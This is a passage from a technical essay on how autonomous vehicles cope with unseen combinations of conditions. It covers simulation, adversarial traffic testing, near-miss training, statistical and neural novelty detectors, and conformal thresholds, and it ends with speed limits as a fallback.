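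The NIST finding is about testing programs that people wrote. A test can expose a faulty combination by running it once, whereas a model usually needs many examples of a combination to learn it. For example, a formula for the nine drives that gives every value and every pair of values its own effect has 33 free numbers (one baseline, eight for single values and 24 for pairs), too many for nine observations to determine. A covering table is best used as a checklist of what to collect, with many recordings for each row.

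The table also leaves out the case that mattered most in the snow example, a pedestrian on a snowy night. Drive 9 combines snow and night, but with a car ahead. The company would need the 27-drive table to include the pedestrian case. No table of any size would contain the Austin crash unless someone had thought to list "an officer's earlier order" as a factor.

Fleets can also pick out useful records as they drive. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares a human driver's actions with those the automated system would have taken and uses the differences to find rare events. They add that the literature gives no details. Shadow mode finds only events that the fleet happens to meet, and a covering table will eventually include a drive too dangerous to attempt. Supporters of wider data turn to simulation for such cases.

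### Randomised simulators

A conventional simulator computes each scene from equations for light, motion and friction, with settings that engineers choose. In domain randomisation, the program instead picks the settings at random before every practice run. It varies the friction coefficient, brake delay, lighting and surface textures over wider ranges than the engineers expect to meet, and one model trains on all the runs. The engineers hope that real conditions will then resemble just another random variation. OpenAI used the method in 2018 and 2019 to train a robot hand in simulation, first to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

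Domain randomisation helps with missing combinations because it can draw each condition independently. If half of the simulated runs are at night and half are in snow, about a quarter are in snow at night, regardless of where the company's real cars were based. Randomising over a wide range can also make a model more cautious. A car braking from 30 km/h needs about 4 metres to stop when the friction coefficient is 0.9 and about 35 metres when it is 0.1. A model that has to be safe across that whole range may drive as if every road were icy unless it can estimate the friction from how the car responds.

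One objection is that the simulator may leave out whatever makes the combination dangerous. It varies only the conditions the engineers listed, and its equations determine how those conditions interact. If nobody modelled headlight glare off falling snow, a model trained on a million simulated snowy nights will learn a detection distance that is too long. Supporters reply that physics covers many combinations nobody has recorded, since the equations for friction are the same by day and by night. They can also correct a simulator with a few real measurements, which are much easier to get than a full training set. This reply is good where the physics is well understood, as it is for braking, but less convincing for the behaviour of other drivers.

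### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

To simulate other drivers, a group around Liu and Feng started with a model of natural traffic, built from recordings, that gives the probability of each manoeuvre. They then made the simulated cars around the test vehicle perform dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real drivers would. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues simulated 2,000 km of driving in natural traffic and another 2,000 km in the altered traffic. The overall distributions of gaps between vehicles and times to collision were similar, but the altered traffic produced many more very short gaps and times to collision.

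Such a test exaggerates danger, so the crash count needs a correction. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an encounter $x$ in natural traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated crash rate over $n$ encounters is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\text{crash}(x_i)$$

where $\text{crash}(x_i)$ is 1 if the test vehicle crashes and 0 otherwise. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and the test vehicle crashes in a tenth of those. It would take about 100 million natural encounters to see 100 crashes. If the simulated drivers cut in once in every ten encounters, 10,000 encounters are enough. Each crash then counts as only 0.0001 of a crash, because the cut-in was 10,000 times more frequent than in reality, and the estimate is one in a million either way.

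This works well for short encounters. Over a long drive among many cars, however, the correction multiplies many such ratios together, and a few very large weights can dominate the sum. Liu and Feng write that the resulting variance made earlier methods severely inefficient for complex scenes. In 2023, their group introduced dense reinforcement learning to address this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Here, the program controls the surrounding cars. The method deletes the moments when nothing dangerous can happen and joins the rest together, so the program learns which manoeuvre to make, and when, from only the critical moments.

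In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues report that their method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times more efficient. They also tried it on a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on highway and urban test tracks with virtual surrounding traffic. Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, gives the gain as a factor of 1,000 in the headline but as a 99.99% reduction in test miles in the text, which would be a factor of 10,000. Both figures are within the researchers' range.

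But this method has the same gap as the records, because $P(x)$ comes from recordings of natural traffic. If those recordings give a manoeuvre zero probability, any crash it causes has a weight of zero, however often the simulator stages it. Reweighting had the same limit at the edge of the training data's support. The 2023 work also dealt mainly with moving objects and the shape of the road, according to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, which names weather as a possible extension. Snowy nights were therefore mostly outside its scope. The method is good at finding rare arrangements of familiar traffic, such as two cars cutting in at the same moment.

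Finding a failure also doesn't repair it, so newer work uses dangerous traffic for training as well as testing. For example, GA2AD, a framework from Harbin Institute of Technology, generates high-risk encounters in a controlled way. In the institute's announcement, *Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress in Adaptive Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Ci and Xu (2026) say that the framework substantially improves safety in mixed traffic.

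### Simulators learned from video

The main objection to simulators applies most directly to learned ones, because a simulator trained on a company's past drives may lack the same combinations of conditions that were missing from those drives. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that most of the industry's simulation models for driving train only on the road data their makers collect, and so learn from limited experience.

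Waymo built its World Model, introduced in February, by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. The company says this approach lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Its demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a tropical street with palm trees under snow. The last is an out-of-distribution combination in the strict sense, because palm trees and snow are each ordinary on a street.

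Engineers can use the simulator to change the car's actions in a recorded drive, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or change the weather and time of day with a written instruction. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place. That may be the best answer to the objection, because the footage shows a real scene, and anyone's video of a snowy night could then fill the company's empty cell.

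The chipmaker NVIDIA claims more for its own world models, saying they produce "unlimited novel situations" for training and testing. But NVIDIA sells these tools, and a model can produce an unlimited number of scenes that cover only a limited range of situations.

Waymo's reply largely holds for the look of a scene, since web video does contain snow at night. It is weaker for lidar, because falling snow scatters laser pulses and ordinary video doesn't record that. The simulator presumably learned about lidar from Waymo's own cars, in the places where they have driven. For a kind of snowfall those cars have never encountered, the simulated lidar readings are guesses, so the unknown $d$ has moved from the driving model into the simulator.

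Realism is therefore the central issue, and Waymo's announcement includes videos but no measurements of it. *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* says Genie 3's test videos range from believable to uncanny. The article also explains that Waymo would want such a tool because its early test cities, such as Phoenix, were consistently sunny, while its new markets include Boston and Washington.

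Researchers can measure a simulator's realism where crashes are common enough. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan and colleagues, from the Michigan group, compared a learned traffic simulator with police records from a single roundabout. Real drivers there crashed 1.21 times per 10,000 km, and simulated drivers 1.25 times. The types and severity of the crashes matched well too. The result is impressive, though it comes from the simulator's own makers. The comparison was possible only because the roundabout is so dangerous, with a crash rate about 65 times the human average that Mcity, the Michigan group's test facility, has used as a benchmark. For a combination that nobody has recorded, there is no real crash rate to compare with.

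Supporters can fairly answer that checking a simulator takes fewer real cases than training a car. A few dozen drives on snowy nights might reveal that the simulated lidar is wrong, even if they are too few to train on. Someone still has to make those drives, however, so simulation reduces the need for real records of a combination but does not remove it.

### Training on near misses

Companies can also learn more from the near misses they record. Crashes are rare, but a car that brakes just in time has met almost the same situation as one that brakes too late. A common way to find near misses is to calculate time-to-collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time-to-collision of two seconds. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), which argues that crash prediction must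 draw on crashes that didn't happen, lists this measure among several that researchers can use to assess each vehicle's risk second by second.

An earlier British project, D-RISK, collected both kinds of event from accident reports, dashcam and CCTV footage, and stories from the public. Traffic Technology Today reports a six-fold improvement in detecting collision risks over traditionally trained vehicles. That figure is the consortium's own, from research in 2022, and it measures how well vehicles detect danger, not how well they avoid it.

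The Michigan group published a larger claim in *Nature Communications* in 2026, and Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* explains the reasoning. Engineers who find a weakness usually add a lot of crash data to teach the model what not to do, but Liu says new problems may then appear. A near miss adds an example of what to do, because the car got through the situation. Near misses are also about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. *Self-driving cars* from CCAT, the transport research centre that helped fund the work, adds that the method generates valuable training situations in simulation and prioritises them. A software release from the same laboratory, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), probably belongs to this study. If so, the group has extended dense learning from testing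 cars to training them.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and crashes as often as the average human driver, about three times per million miles, would have 12 crashes a week to learn from. It would also have about 12,000 near misses if the ratio from simulation, a thousand near misses per crash, held on real roads. That ratio depends on how a near miss is defined. A threshold of three seconds to collision will produce far more near misses than a threshold of one second, but most of the extra ones will be less informative.

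The main reported result is a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity, which has a test track in Ann Arbor. Michigan Engineering also writes "up to 90%", which would make it the best case rather than the typical one. Neither account defines the measure or gives the baseline. The figure reads most naturally as 90% fewer crashes, but it could be some other score. If the comparison is with the same car before the extra training, the gain may come largely from more practice of any kind. Only a comparison with a car that had equal training on crashes alone would show what the near misses contributed.

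The value of a percentage cut in crashes also depends on the starting crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware in about 3,500 simulated episodes on a route at Mcity with roundabouts, traffic lights and unprotected left turns. Autoware's crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. A 90% cut would leave such a system at about 100 times the human rate. The same cut would be a remarkable achievement for a system that already drives as safely as people do.

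A fleet's near-miss data also cover only the conditions it has driven in, so a company that parks its cars on snowy nights has no near misses from those nights. It can create some by adding snow to a dry-night near miss in a simulator, if the simulator models snow accurately. Another company may have real ones, but driving companies have been reluctant to share such data. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines why.

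## The case for detecting novelty while the system runs

Even if every driving company shared its near misses, some car would still meet conditions that nobody had recorded. Supporters of runtime monitoring therefore want a system to detect when its situation is new. A monitor has the practical advantage of needing data only on normal operation. The company in the snow example has no records of snowy nights, but a program can compare each new scene with the usual conditions recorded in the company's 10,000 drives.

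Smyth made this argument in the 1990s in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, writing about the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. An antenna can fail in thousands of ways, each very unlikely. Training a model on all of them is impractical, yet there is a significant chance that at least one will occur. With 2,000 possible faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is about 86%.

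Checking that a system is inside its operational design domain isn't enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows this with a model built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the model's domain, but the model may also fail to recognize a rare European sign that is inside it, either because few training images showed that sign or because the training settings with the best overall score produced a model that didn't learn it.

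### Two ordinary readings that make an alarm

Factories used control charts to monitor their processes long before they used neural networks. A control chart plots a measurement over time between two limits, often set three standard deviations above and below the average. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause.

Suppose a sealed gas tank has a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor, and engineers rescale both readings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pressure rises with temperature, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. One day the sensors read (2, 2), so temperature and pressure are both higher than usual. Later they read (2, −2). The tank is hot but the pressure is low, which could mean a leak or a broken sensor.

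Both readings are within two standard deviations on each sensor, so neither chart raises an alarm. Tightening the limits wouldn't separate them, because the temperature is the same both times and the pressure is equally far from its average. It would also flag about 5% of each sensor's normal readings. What separates the two cases is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading is from the average while allowing for the correlation $\rho$:

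$$D^2=\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The score is $0.4/0.0975\approx 4.1$ for (2, 2) and $15.6/0.0975=160$ for (2, −2). If the readings follow a bell curve, 99.9% of normal ones score below 13.8, so the hot tank with low pressure is far outside the limit. The difference between the two sensors normally has a standard deviation of only 0.32, and here the difference is 4, more than twelve times that.

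For any number of sensors, engineers put the averages into a vector $\bar{x}$ and the variances and covariances into a matrix $S$, and plot

$$T^2=(x-\bar{x})^{\top}S^{-1}(x-\bar{x})$$

This is Hotelling's T-squared, which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1947 and applied to bombsights. SAS's *Multivariate Control Charts* recommends a joint chart of this kind whenever the variables are correlated. Another advantage of a joint chart is its single false-alarm rate. A hundred independent sensors, each with its own 99.9% limits, would together raise a false alarm on about 9.5% of normal readings.

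T-squared also needs relatively little data. Ten sensors require estimates of ten averages and 55 variances and covariances, whereas ten factors with five values each had 9,765,625 combinations to fill. But estimates from few readings are less certain, so the limit must be higher. If engineers estimate the averages and covariance matrix for two sensors from only 20 readings, the correct 99.9% limit rises from 13.8 to about 23.

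When there are many sensors, engineers often reduce the readings to a few principal components, which are weighted sums that account for most of the variation. In an example in JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, three components cover over 94% of the variation in seven colour and six size measurements. A T-squared chart of only the main components can miss unusual combinations of readings. The two tank sensors have one main component, proportional to their sum, which accounts for 97.5% of the variation. For (2, −2) that sum is zero, its most ordinary value, so the chart would not flag the reading.

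JMP therefore suggests also plotting the residual, the part of a reading that the chosen components can't reproduce. If $\hat{x}$ is the reading rebuilt from the components, the chart shows $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, usually after scaling it by its normal size:

| Reading | T-squared, both sensors | T-squared, main component only | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 160 | 0 | 160 |

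A high T-squared on the main components means that the sensor readings are varying in a familiar pattern but by an unusually large amount. An out-of-distribution combination of readings will typically show up instead as a high residual, which means that the sensors have stopped moving together in the usual way.

But T-squared works from averages and pairwise correlations, so it can miss some new combinations. Suppose a plant has three valves and always runs with none or exactly two of them closed, each arrangement equally often. If "open" is 1 and "closed" is −1, every pair of valves has a correlation of zero. All eight possible settings then have a T-squared of 3, including all three valves closed, which has never occurred.

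T-squared also doesn't suit yes-or-no factors very well. If "night" and "snow" are each 1 or 0, the company's 10,000 drives give a snowy night a T-squared of 14.0, just over the 13.8 limit (which strictly doesn't apply, since these factors don't follow a bell curve). But most of that score comes from snow being uncommon, and only a little from the records containing no snowy nights. A snowy night would have scored 11.3 even if light and weather had been unrelated in the records.

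### Novelty detection for neural networks

In the early 1990s, engineers who wanted to use neural networks in industry had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel input as an important source of error. Bishop described a way to measure how novel each input was, investigated how novelty related to the reliability of the network's output, and applied the method to an oil pipeline. According to *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), such pipelines carry a mixture of oil, water and gas, and the aim was to monitor the flow from outside the pipe with a model learned from labelled data.

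One natural measure of novelty is density. Engineers fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and treat a new input as novel where that density is low. Smyth combined this idea with an ordinary classifier. The antenna's monitoring program took readings such as motor current 50 times a second and summarised every four seconds of them in 12 numbers. A small neural network then divided its probability among four states: normal, and three common faults. Since the four probabilities had to sum to one, the network had no way to report a fifth state. Smyth added an "unknown" state and calculated its probability with Bayes' rule:

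$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{unknown})\,P(\text{unknown})}{p(x\mid\text{unknown})\,P(\text{unknown})+p(x\mid\text{known})\,P(\text{known})}$$

Smyth estimated the density for known states from the training data. There are no data for unknown states, so Smyth assumed a flat density over a bounded range, and admitted that choosing a density for them is "basically ill-posed".

The choice of range can matter a lot. As a hypothetical example, suppose unknown states have a prior probability of 1% and a flat density of 0.01. A typical reading with a known-state density of 1 then has about a 0.01% chance of being unknown, while a reading with a known-state density of 0.00001 has a 91% chance. If the engineers had allowed a range ten times as wide, the flat density would be 0.001, and the second reading would have only a 50% chance of being unknown.

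In an hour-long test on a 34-metre antenna in California, the combined model assigned several readings to the unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, before anyone had introduced a fault. Smyth checked the sensor data for this apparent false alarm and found large disturbances of unknown origin at that point. The network without the density model also reacted to the disturbances, but classified them as one of its known faults. In further tests, Smyth left known faults out of the training data and then presented them to the combined model, which labelled them all as unknown.

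The density model used only two of the 12 numbers, because such models need far more data as the number of inputs grows. High density can also be misleading when there are many inputs. With 100 independent sensors, a normal reading has a T-squared of about 100, give or take 14. A reading with every sensor exactly at its average scores 0, where the density is highest. Normal operation almost never produces such a reading, but a frozen display might, so a well-designed monitor would also raise an alarm when the score is near 0.

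### What a network's own numbers reveal

A camera image has millions of pixels, so most recent monitors use numbers the network already computes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from simple softmax scores in 2017 to energy scores in 2020 and many refinements since.

A classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The simplest monitor takes the largest probability and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

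$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) has the same problem as Smyth's four-state network. If a network's only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, the probabilities it assigns to an image of a kangaroo must still add up to one, and the pedestrian class may get nearly all of that total. MSP also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 2, −6 and −7, although the evidence for every class is much weaker in the second case.

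The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The strong logits have an energy of about −9 and the weak ones about −2, and higher energy indicates more novelty. However, energy is low whenever any one class receives strong evidence. A clear view of a pedestrian can therefore have low energy even in a setting the car has never encountered, because the formula doesn't measure whether the parts of the scene belong together.

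Distance in feature space applies T-squared inside the network. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the network computes just before its logits, $\mu_k$ their average for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix:

$$d^2(x)=\min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

This can detect unusual combinations, as it did with the hot tank at low pressure, but only if the features record the conditions involved. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in any weather may have done so by discarding information about the weather. Snow then doesn't change $h(x)$, so the distance stays small on a snowy night. As such a network gets better at ignoring a condition, its features become less useful for detecting that condition, even when it matters in some other way.

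Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs $f_1,\dots,f_M$ disagree:

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar{f}(x)\bigr)^2$$

The networks all fit the training data, so they should agree there but may differ elsewhere. If their predictions implied different values for the unknown $d$ in the snow example, they would disagree on a snowy night, and that disagreement would be a useful warning. But if the networks all have the same design, they may all add the effects of night and snow and predict 30 metres. If the true distance is 15 metres, that prediction is dangerous, but $V(x)$ is zero because the networks agree.

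Reconstruction error is the nonlinear version of the residual chart. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Engineers train one on normal data and score each new input $x$ against its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, expecting the network to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. However, a flexible autoencoder may rebuild them well, especially if they consist of familiar pieces. Complicated scenes are also harder to rebuild than simple ones, so a busy but familiar intersection can get a higher score than an empty road in a new country.

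Recent tests on driving data suggest that these weaknesses are serious. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) presents a monitor for models that predict where other road users will go. One of its datasets, Shifts, has 388,406 training sequences and 36,804 test sequences, each ten seconds long, and the test set adds new cities as well as rain, sleet and snow. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random novel case gets a higher novelty score than a random normal one, so guessing gets 50%. Two ensembles of five models each reached 52.1% and 50.9%, no better than single models of the same kinds. An autoencoder's reconstruction error got exactly 50%.

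The new monitor leaves the existing model's encoder unchanged and trains an additional decoder to predict the later half of each road user's recorded past path from the earlier half. Both halves have already happened, so the monitor can compute the prediction error while the system runs. The novelty score is the length of the gradient of this error with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer. It indicates how strongly those inputs would have to change to fit what the road user did.

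This reached 71.0% on Shifts, against 56.8% for the best earlier method compared. Using the prediction error itself as the score gave only 51.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the gradient. On another dataset, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect them, reaching 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2% respectively.

That is progress, but at 71% a normal scene is still rated more novel than a novel one in 29 of every 100 comparisons. The tests also used mostly new values of single factors, such as a new city or a missing manoeuvre, and did not separately measure new combinations of familiar values. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that there is no settled best practice for detecting shifts in high-dimensional data. They want models both to generalise to changed conditions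 and to reject classes they never learned, so in their view monitoring and wider training belong together.

### Setting the threshold

The bell-curve limit of 13.8 doesn't apply to an energy score or a reconstruction error, which follow no standard curve. A conformal p-value avoids the problem by comparing the new score with scores from real normal cases. Engineers set aside $n$ normal cases that played no part in training and compute their scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new case with score $s$ then gets

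$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\geq s\}}{n+1}$$

where the symbol # means "the number of". With 999 set-aside cases, of which four score at least as high as the new one, $p=5/1000=0.005$. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever $p\leq 0.01$, it will flag at most 1% of normal cases on average. The reason is simple. If the new case is also normal, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of being among the top ten.

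This holds for any score and any distribution, as long as the order of the cases carries no information. Frames from one video don't meet this condition, because each frame resembles the one before it. A company would do better to use one score per drive, or to take frames from many separate drives. With $n$ normal cases, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a company that wants a false-alarm rate of one in a million needs about a million normal cases to set the threshold.

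The method does not guarantee that a monitor will catch novel scenes. A monitor that scored scenes at random would have the same 1% false-alarm rate, but would flag only 1% of novel scenes.

The 1% is also an average over all normal conditions, so the rate can be much higher in some conditions than in others. Suppose a company accepts a rate of 5%, and one drive in ten is in snow. If snowy drives all have higher scores than dry ones, the monitor will flag half of the snowy drives and none of the others. A separate threshold for each kind of weather would solve this, but setting one for snowy nights would require normal cases from snowy nights.

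Other early work tried to reduce the number of arbitrary choices. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* describes a detector that gradually builds a model of normal states during training, and uses the same threshold to build that model and to flag novel data in service.

### Adding up weak evidence

Many changes are too small for any single reading to reveal. A pump may wear slowly, or a new city may make all of a car's scores slightly higher than before. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

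$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+s_t-k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the score at time $t$, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at every step so that the sum falls back towards zero when scores are normal. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a limit $h$. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the monitor gives one false alarm in roughly 940 readings and detects the fault after about ten readings. A limit on single readings with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 readings. For a large, sudden jump, the single-reading limit reacts at least as fast, so engineers often use both.

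A test martingale does something similar with p-values, and one can think of it as a bet. The monitor starts with one unit of money and at each reading multiplies it by a payoff that is large when $p$ is small, for example

$$f(p)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average payoff is exactly 1, so the game is fair. The chance that the money ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. A p-value of 0.0625 doubles the money. That is nothing unusual on its own, since one normal reading in 16 gives a p-value that low, but ten in a row multiply the money by 1,024 and set off an alarm at that limit. (The guarantee requires comparing each reading with all the earlier ones and breaking ties at random.)

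The weakness is that a fair game with such payoffs usually loses money slowly. After 100 normal readings, the monitor typically has less than a hundred-millionth of a unit left. If a real change then occurs, that money has to double nearly 28 times to return to its starting value. The usual fix is to top the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that. The martingale then behaves like a CUSUM, and the lifetime guarantee becomes one about how often false alarms occur.

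Adding up scores can also reveal novelty that no single reading shows. About 8% of normal readings fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of the sensor's average, so one such reading is unremarkable, but twenty in a row probably mean that the sensor has stuck. None of this helps with a situation that develops and ends within a few seconds, as the Austin crash did.

### Scoring the parts and how they fit together

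*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of a cup with its handle on the inside. The cup and the handle are each normal and only their arrangement is new, so the paper's method, CoOD, scores the parts and the arrangement separately. CoOD needs no further training. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in the same feature space, so that one can measure how well a picture matches a phrase.

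A language model begins by listing the visible parts of each class, such as the handle and body of a cup. For a new image, CoOD uses CLIP to find the region that best matches each part and blurs everything else. The component shift score is high when the image matches some class $y$ and each region matches the part it is supposed to be:

$$\text{CSS}(x)=\max_y\;P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{m_y}\sum_{j=1}^{m_y}P(\text{part } j\mid x_{yj})$$

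Here $m_y$ is the number of parts in the class and $x_{yj}$ is the image with everything except part $j$ blurred.

For the arrangement, CoOD picks out small patches of each part and pairs them with patches in a normal reference image, choosing the pairs that look most alike. It then shifts, turns and stretches one set of positions to fit the other as closely as it can. The compositional consistency score averages over the pairs how similar they look, and discounts each pair that still doesn't line up:

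$$\text{CCS}(x)=\max_y\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}e^{-(\text{remaining distance})^2}\cdot\text{similarity}$$

A misplaced cup handle resembles a normal handle, but no simple shift or stretch puts both the handle and the cup's body in their normal positions. The final score is $\text{CSS}+\alpha\,\text{CCS}$, where $\alpha$ is a weight, and a low score indicates novelty.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two kinds of new combination. For one, an image generator drew familiar objects with a part mounted in an impossible position. For the other, they regrouped classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so that the normal and novel classes shared similar parts in different arrangements. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the share of novel images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones:

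| Score | Impossible objects | Regrouped photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score adapted to CLIP | 54.5% (95.5%) | 68.8% (78.0%) |
| Energy | 59.1% (93.8%) | 65.5% (82.1%) |
| ViM | 76.3% (55.4%) | 55.6% (89.3%) |
| CoOD, fast version | 81.1% (58.0%) | 64.6% (83.4%) |
| CoOD | 94.2% (46.4%) | 75.4% (66.7%) |

Softmax and energy scores barely beat guessing on the impossible objects, which supports the suspicion that strong evidence for a familiar part hides a strange combination. ViM, the best of the older scores on these objects, combines the logits with a residual in feature space, much like the residual chart. CoOD is clearly ahead on both tests, but at that threshold it still passes nearly half of the impossible objects and two-thirds of the regrouped photographs as normal.

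Speed is another obstacle. On a server with a powerful graphics card, CoOD processed 1.5 images a second, against 89 for the softmax score. At CoOD's rate, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers more than five metres between checks. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to older methods for finding and matching parts, which they kept to make the comparison fair, so a faster implementation may be possible. They also tested a fast version that processed 85 images a second, but it skips the masks for individual parts and the check on arrangement. On the regrouped photographs, it did worse than the softmax score.

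CoOD is the most direct attempt so far to detect novel combinations, but it mostly scores combinations of shapes. It is unclear how far the idea extends beyond objects. The parts of a cup, a car or a road sign have definite places, but night and snow have no positions relative to each other, so a misfit between them would not show up as a part in the wrong place.

### Asking whether a scene makes sense

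Language can describe many more kinds of combination. A traffic light is normal on a road and so is a truck, but a traffic light on the back of a truck should not make a car stop or go. A large language model can draw this distinction from its training text, without any driving record of such a scene. In principle, one can describe any scene to such a model and ask whether anything in it is odd or dangerous.

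The difficulty is time, and Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with it by dividing the work. A fast detector checks every scene, and only when it finds something unusual does a slower language model consider whether the thing is dangerous. The fast detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a vector $e$, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It compares $e$ with the stored embeddings $e_i$ of the robot's earlier normal experience:

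$$s(e)=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The score is therefore high when no earlier scene is very similar to the current one. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and taking the value that 95% of the scores stay below. They mention that conformal methods could turn this into a precise guarantee.

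They tested the detector on written descriptions of scenes: 1,551 from a warehouse, 840 from a self-driving taxi and 18,400 from an air taxi. The anomalies included strange objects, such as a blank speed limit sign, and strange combinations, such as the traffic light on a truck. Once the stored experience covered enough of the normal concepts, the fast detector was more accurate than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, even when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. A model with 110 million adjustable numbers performed about as well as models with 7 billion.

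The detector improved steadily as the stored scenes covered more concepts, but adding more scenes of the same mixture soon gave diminishing returns. This agrees with the case for wider data, and it means that a monitor also depends on how widely its stored scenes range. A company with a narrow archive will get many false alarms from ordinary things that the archive lacks.

The slow model must separate harmless surprises from dangerous ones. An air taxi doesn't need to react to an airliner on its usual flight path, even if it has never encountered one, but it does need to react to a fighter jet. On such cases, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a safety measure in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did no better than chance. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so such a monitor could probably do better now.

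Checking for novelty was much faster than reasoning about it. On a drone's onboard computer, recognising the objects in view and computing the embedding together took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for 20 checks a second. A reasoned answer from GPT-4 over the network took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed in one simulated flight, 2.5 metres per second, the drone would travel about 47 metres before the answer arrived. The simulated tests assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but even the faster OpenAI model in the timing test took 3.1 seconds. The design therefore depends on the drone being able to wait safely.

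Both stages also depend on the description. In the experiment with a real drone, the program recorded where each object was, such as "on the red box" or "on the ground". Without those locations, the language model could not have distinguished a blocked landing site from an ordinary cluttered floor. In Austin, a description of only the final moment would have seemed normal. A language model could plausibly have detected the problem if the monitor had been designed to keep the officer's earlier order in the description.

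## The case for limiting operation and building in physical knowledge

However good a monitor is, the car still has to respond to its warning. Safety engineers would prefer to depend less on both the monitor and the model. The company in the snow example doesn't know whether its cameras can detect a pedestrian on a snowy night at 15 metres, 30 or 37.5. It could collect data until it knew, or it could limit its cars to 24 km/h on such nights. At that speed, with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and a reaction time of half a second, a car stops in 14.7 metres, which is within even the shortest of the three distances.

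The limit doesn't improve the model, but with it the engineers only have to estimate the shortest plausible detection distance, not know the true one. Their estimate can still be too long, for instance if glare off the snow is worse than they expected.

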